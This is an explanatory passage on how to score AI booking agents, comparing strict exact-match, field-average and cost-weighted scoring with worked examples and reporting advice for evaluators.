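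Some evidence suggests that finer scores agree better with people's ratings of conversations. Acikgoz and colleagues had GPT-4o rate agents' replies from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the database and compliance with the rules. On 90 dialogues, its agreement with human ratings, corrected for chance, was 0.57, compared with 0.41 for traditional all-or-nothing scores. But the human raters used the same three criteria and five-point scale as GPT-4o. The result shows that a grader can predict people's opinions of a conversation better than a success score can, but not that it can better judge whether the agent completed the task.

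### Putting a price on each error

One way to choose between strict and graded scoring is to look at costs. Suppose a train booking has five fields, and a failed booking costs the user £50. The prices in this table are invented.

| Wrong field | Result | Cost to the user | Share of a failed booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Useless ticket | £50 | 1 |
| Day | Useless ticket | £50 | 1 |
| Number of tickets | One ticket missing | £25 | 0.5 |
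| Departure time | An hour's wait | £20 | 0.4 |
| Seat | Aisle instead of window | £5 | 0.1 |

If cᵢ is the cost of an error in field i, as a share of a failed booking, then

Booking score = max(0, 1 − Σ cᵢ),

where the sum covers the wrong fields. If every cost is 1, any error gives 0 and the score is exact match. If every cost is 1/5, the score is the share of fields that are right. Costs near 1 therefore justify strict scoring, while small and roughly equal costs justify a field average.

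Suppose two systems each make 100 bookings. System A gets 80 entirely right and gets all five fields wrong in the other 20. System B gets 60 entirely right and gets one field wrong in each of the other 40.

| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Field average | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Cost-based, if B gets the day wrong | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Cost-based, if B gets the number of tickets wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 |
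| Cost-based, if B gets the seat wrong | 0.80 | 0.96 |

System B's penalty-based score is 1 − 0.4c, where c is the penalty for its usual error, so the ranking of the two systems reverses at c = 0.5. B's exact-match score and field average are the same whichever field it gets wrong. Exact match would therefore score B too low if it only confused seats, and the field average would score it much too high if it booked the wrong day.

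The cost of an error also depends on whether someone catches it. Suppose the assistant reads the booking back, and the user spots a wrong day nine times out of ten and corrects it for £1 worth of trouble. The expected cost falls from £50 to 0.1 × £50 + 0.9 × £1, or £5.90, which is about 0.12 of the cost of a failed booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about autonomy. An agent that completes nine tasks in ten but fails unpredictably may still help a person who reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone.

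Because the rule's lower limit is 0, a ticket for the wrong day gets the same score as no booking at all, even though the user has paid for the ticket. If the limit were removed and the wasted fare added to the cost, the wrong ticket would get a negative score. An agent that was unsure of the day would then do better to ask than to guess.

Rabanser and colleagues use a similar calculation for safety. A language model labels each violation of an agent's rules as low, medium or high in severity, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1 to get the safety score. An agent with low-severity violations in 20% of tasks and one with high-severity violations in 5% both score 0.95. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

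### What to report

An evaluator should report a strict score and a graded score together, and list the errors by type. System B's scores, "60% fully correct, 92% of fields correct", could come from a system that confuses seats or from one that books the wrong day. If the evaluator adds "all 40 errors were in the seat", a reader can see that the system is probably usable.

An error list also shows developers what to fix, which neither a strict score nor a graded one does alone. On the car-rental service where reservations usually failed, Coca and colleagues classified 13 of 27 errors as copying errors, in which the tracker copied a wrong value or failed to carry details from the search into the reservation.

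For agents, the report should also include success over repeated attempts and the score of an agent that does nothing. Evaluators should set the penalty for each type of error before they see the results, because in the booking example anyone who set the penalties afterwards could choose the winner. If evaluators publish which fields were wrong in each booking, readers who prefer different penalties can recalculate the score.
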